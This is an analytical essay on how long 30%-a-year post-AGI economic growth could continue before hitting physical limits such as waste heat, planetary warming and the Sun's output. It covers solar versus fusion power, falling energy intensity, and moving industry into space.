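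The rates are also maximums. Grilo (2026) objects briefly in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because the calculation assumes complete automation and estimates how fast the economy could grow if its owners wanted it to. The calculation is still a strong answer to the claim that physics forbids growth of 30% a year, since refuting that claim only requires showing that such growth is possible.

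Binder argues that rapid growth is also likely once AI can do all human work, because of competition. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up, China could soon have a vastly larger industrial base, and even an agreement between the two would have to bind every other country that could acquire the technology. Binder concludes that regulation would slow the expansion but probably not stop it. That may be right, but it is a judgement about politics, and input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

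## How many years of 30% growth the limits allow

In the simplest case, the world uses 20 TW when explosive growth begins, and its energy use then grows in step with output. The table shows how long such an economy could grow before reaching each limit, both at 30% a year and at 100% a year, the rate that Davidson and Hadshar's rough estimates for robots imply.

| Limit | Energy use (TW) | Multiple of today's | Years at 30% a year | Years at 100% a year |
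|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight (warming of about 0.7 °C) | 1,220 | 61 | 16 | 6 |
| Solar panels on nearly all land | 6,000 | 300 | 22 | 8 |
| Warming of 6 °C | 10,500 | 520 | 24 | 9 |
| Average surface temperature of 57 °C | 88,000 | 4,400 | 32 | 12 |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 6,100 | 33 | 13 |
| Surface hot enough to boil water | 220,000 | 11,000 | 35 | 13 |
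| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 19 trillion | 117 | 44 |

The temperature rows assume that all the energy adds heat to the planet, as it does with fission, fusion and fossil fuels. They leave out the response of ice, clouds and water vapour, which would probably increase the warming. The formula Murphy uses gives 260,000 TW for boiling because it treats the greenhouse effect differently, but 30% growth would cover the difference in less than a year. The figure for solar panels on land comes from Binder.

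The years count from the start of 30% growth, not from today. If the world were using 40 TW by then, each limit would be only 2.6 years closer. Murphy put the limit on sunlight about 400 years away at 2.3% growth a year, while at 30% it is 33 years away. In both cases, the economy would be about 6,100 times its present size when it reached the limit.

The rows for 6 °C and 57 °C use thresholds that Balbi and Lingam apply to habitable planets. Ecosystem models suggest that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that survive the heat still lose others they depend on. At an average temperature of around 57 °C, a planet can start to lose its water to space.

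An economy that started with an energy use of 20 TW and increased it by 30% a year would reach 6 °C of warming in 24 years, compared with the roughly 1,000 years that Balbi and Lingam estimate for a planet at 1% growth.

### If output grows faster than energy use

Energy use might grow more slowly than output. If energy intensity fell by 2% a year, energy use would grow by 27.4% a year instead of 30%, and the economy would reach the limit on absorbed sunlight in 36 years instead of 33.

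Even 2% is slightly better than the recent record. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported a 1% fall in 2024 and expected 1.8% for 2025 (*Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*, 2025). An IEA commentary from around the same time (2025) put the average since 2019 at 1.3% a year. The goal governments set at the 2023 climate summit requires about 4%.

A much longer period of explosive growth would require energy intensity to fall much faster. Suppose output grew 30% a year for 50 years while energy use rose only a thousandfold, to 20,000 TW. Output would then be about 500,000 times today's level, so energy intensity would have to fall 500-fold, or by about 12% a year. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) puts the improvement in energy intensity over the past 25 years at about 30%. At 12% a year, the world would match that in less than three years.

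Computing might improve that quickly. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule and that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If each operation erases about ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times today's figure. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

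In an economy that produced nothing except computation, a 200-fold improvement in chips would let 30% growth continue for another 20 years before reaching each limit. The full improvement of three million times would allow another 57 years rather than 20.

Forethought expects even more from software, about twelve orders of magnitude, but this estimate is much less reliable. Forethought starts from a guess, made in early 2025, that training GPT-6 would take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. It then adds four to ten orders of magnitude because AI could learn more efficiently than a brain, and takes roughly the middle of the resulting range. The estimate also mainly concerns the computation needed to train a system, which may not fall at the same rate as the energy the system uses per task.

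In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the researcher Carl Shulman imagines computers as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. A million watts per person would power 50,000 such computers. If each did work worth $100 an hour around the clock, together they would produce roughly $50 billion a year for every person alive. That is thousands of times as much value per watt as the world economy produces now, so it would more than cover the 500-fold fall.

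But the $50 billion figure values the work at today's wages. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's time to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of a piece of toast, because the supply of skilled thinking would grow much faster than the supply of energy. If prices fell that far, most of the $50 billion would not appear in gross world product.

People would also still want physical goods, and making those more efficiently is harder. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires. Even if engineers cut the energy needed for physical goods to a quarter, an economy using a thousand times today's energy could make at most 4,000 times as many goods. If total output had grown 500,000-fold, goods would account for less than 1% of it at today's prices. Murphy and Hanson disagree about whether the rest could be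 worth that much.

Statisticians could gather evidence on this in the early years of widespread automation by tracking the energy intensity of factories and data centres separately. If energy intensity fell by 10% a year or more across the whole economy while robots and factories were multiplying, growth could continue for much longer before reaching the limits. A similar fall in data centres alone would not have this effect unless people also came to spend nearly all their money on what data centres produce.

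### Where the energy comes from

Solar power warms the planet much less than fusion or fission does, but panels still add some heat, because they are usually darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam give a formula for the extra heat Q from panels that capture power P:

Q = P(a − b)/(1 − b).

Here a is the share of sunlight Earth reflects, about 0.3, and b is the share the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they capture, and panels that reflect 10% add about 0.22. Fusion and fission add a full watt.

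These figures are too favorable to solar power because they are calculated as if panels turned all the light they absorb into useful energy. A black panel that converts 20% of the light has to cover five times the area of a perfectly efficient one for the same output, so it adds 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. That is still half as much as a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity. The added heat also depends on the surface the panels cover. Open ocean reflects only about 6% of sunlight, so dark panels floating on it would add little heat, while the same panels on pale desert sand would add a lot.

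An economy that relied on solar power could therefore grow past the 6 °C row of the table without causing that much warming, but it could not keep growing indefinitely. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet and captured all 174,000 TW of sunlight, Earth would warm by about 27 °C, according to Balbi and Lingam's heat balance. Better panels would not postpone the limits by much. Shulman mentions an extreme theoretical efficiency of about 77%, but at 30% growth each doubling of efficiency adds only 2.6 years.

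Balbi and Lingam also mention offsetting waste heat by reflecting sunlight with particles in the atmosphere or screens in space. This could help an economy that ran on fusion, up to a point. At its present temperature, Earth radiates about 122,000 TW, wherever the heat comes from. Even if a screen blocked all sunlight, leaving none for plants, fusion could supply only that much before the planet warmed. The economy would again have 33 years of growth.

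The choice between solar and fusion would depend mostly on their costs and on how quickly machines could build them. A working commercial fusion plant would provide evidence on both. For solar power, the main uncertainty is the effect on climate. Balbi and Lingam cite studies that found solar panels caused local warming in some places and cooling in others. Measurements from much larger solar farms, combined with climate models, would show how much heat thousands of terawatts of solar power would add.

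### Moving industry off Earth

Shulman expects growth far above 30% a year but accepts the heat limit. If people built too many nuclear plants, Shulman says, "eventually the oceans would boil". The interview suggests that Earth could sustain energy use equal to about 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 10,000–20,000 TW. For comparison, all the world's plants and algae capture about 100 TW.

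An economy growing by 30% a year would use up that budget in 24 to 26 years. But Shulman thinks energy systems could eventually double every month, and at that rate the budget would last less than a year.

Shulman's answer is to move industry into space, starting with computing. A computer that designs drugs doesn't need to be near the people who will take them, since it can transmit the designs. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. A factor of two billion allows another 82 years of 30% growth.

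Moving power stations into space would avoid the extra warming only if the machines that use the energy moved too. Extra energy sent down to Earth from panels or mirrors in space would warm the planet much as fusion would. It is easy to imagine moving data centres, but much harder to imagine moving the production of food, clothing and housing.

A computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it. At about 27 °C, a surface radiates at most 460 watts per square metre from each side. A data centre that used one gigawatt would therefore need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, if neither side faced the Sun or Earth. Running the radiator 50 °C hotter would nearly halve that area. The solar panels would cover almost three square kilometres if they converted 25% of the sunlight. Cooling such a data centre is therefore a serious engineering problem, but it is physically possible.

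Timing is a more awkward problem, because the economy would have to start building in space before energy use on Earth reached its limit. Suppose energy use on Earth stopped rising at 20,000 TW. To keep the total growing by 30%, industry in space would have to add 6,000 TW in the following year. Radiating that much heat at room temperature would take more than six million square kilometres of new radiators, about two-thirds of the area of the United States. The economy would therefore already need a vast industry in space by then, or one that could grow much faster than 30% a year.

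Large data centres in orbit would provide some evidence on whether this is feasible, by showing how much the equipment weighs, how long it lasts and what it costs to launch. They would not show that industry in space could double every 2.6 years for decades. Such growth would probably require machines to make panels, radiators and eventually chips from material on the Moon or asteroids. A small factory there that could produce most of its own parts would be much stronger evidence than any number of satellites launched from Earth.

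Growth at 30% a year could not continue for long once the economy was using the Sun's whole output, because almost all other stars are too far away to reach in time. The Milky Way's stars together give off roughly a hundred billion times as much light as the Sun, enough for another 97 years of growth at that rate, but the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

Suppose machines spread from the Sun in every direction at the speed of light. After t years, the volume they had reached would be proportional to t³ and would be growing at a rate of 3/t a year. That rate drops below 30% annual growth after about 11 years, when the machines would have reached fewer than 20 star systems. After a century it is down to 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. Expansion to other stars could therefore extend the 117 years in the table by a decade or two at most, if energy use still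 kept pace with output.

Real spacecraft would be far slower. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates of about 100,000 years to reach neighbouring stars with chemical rockets, and between ten million and a billion years to settle the whole galaxy.
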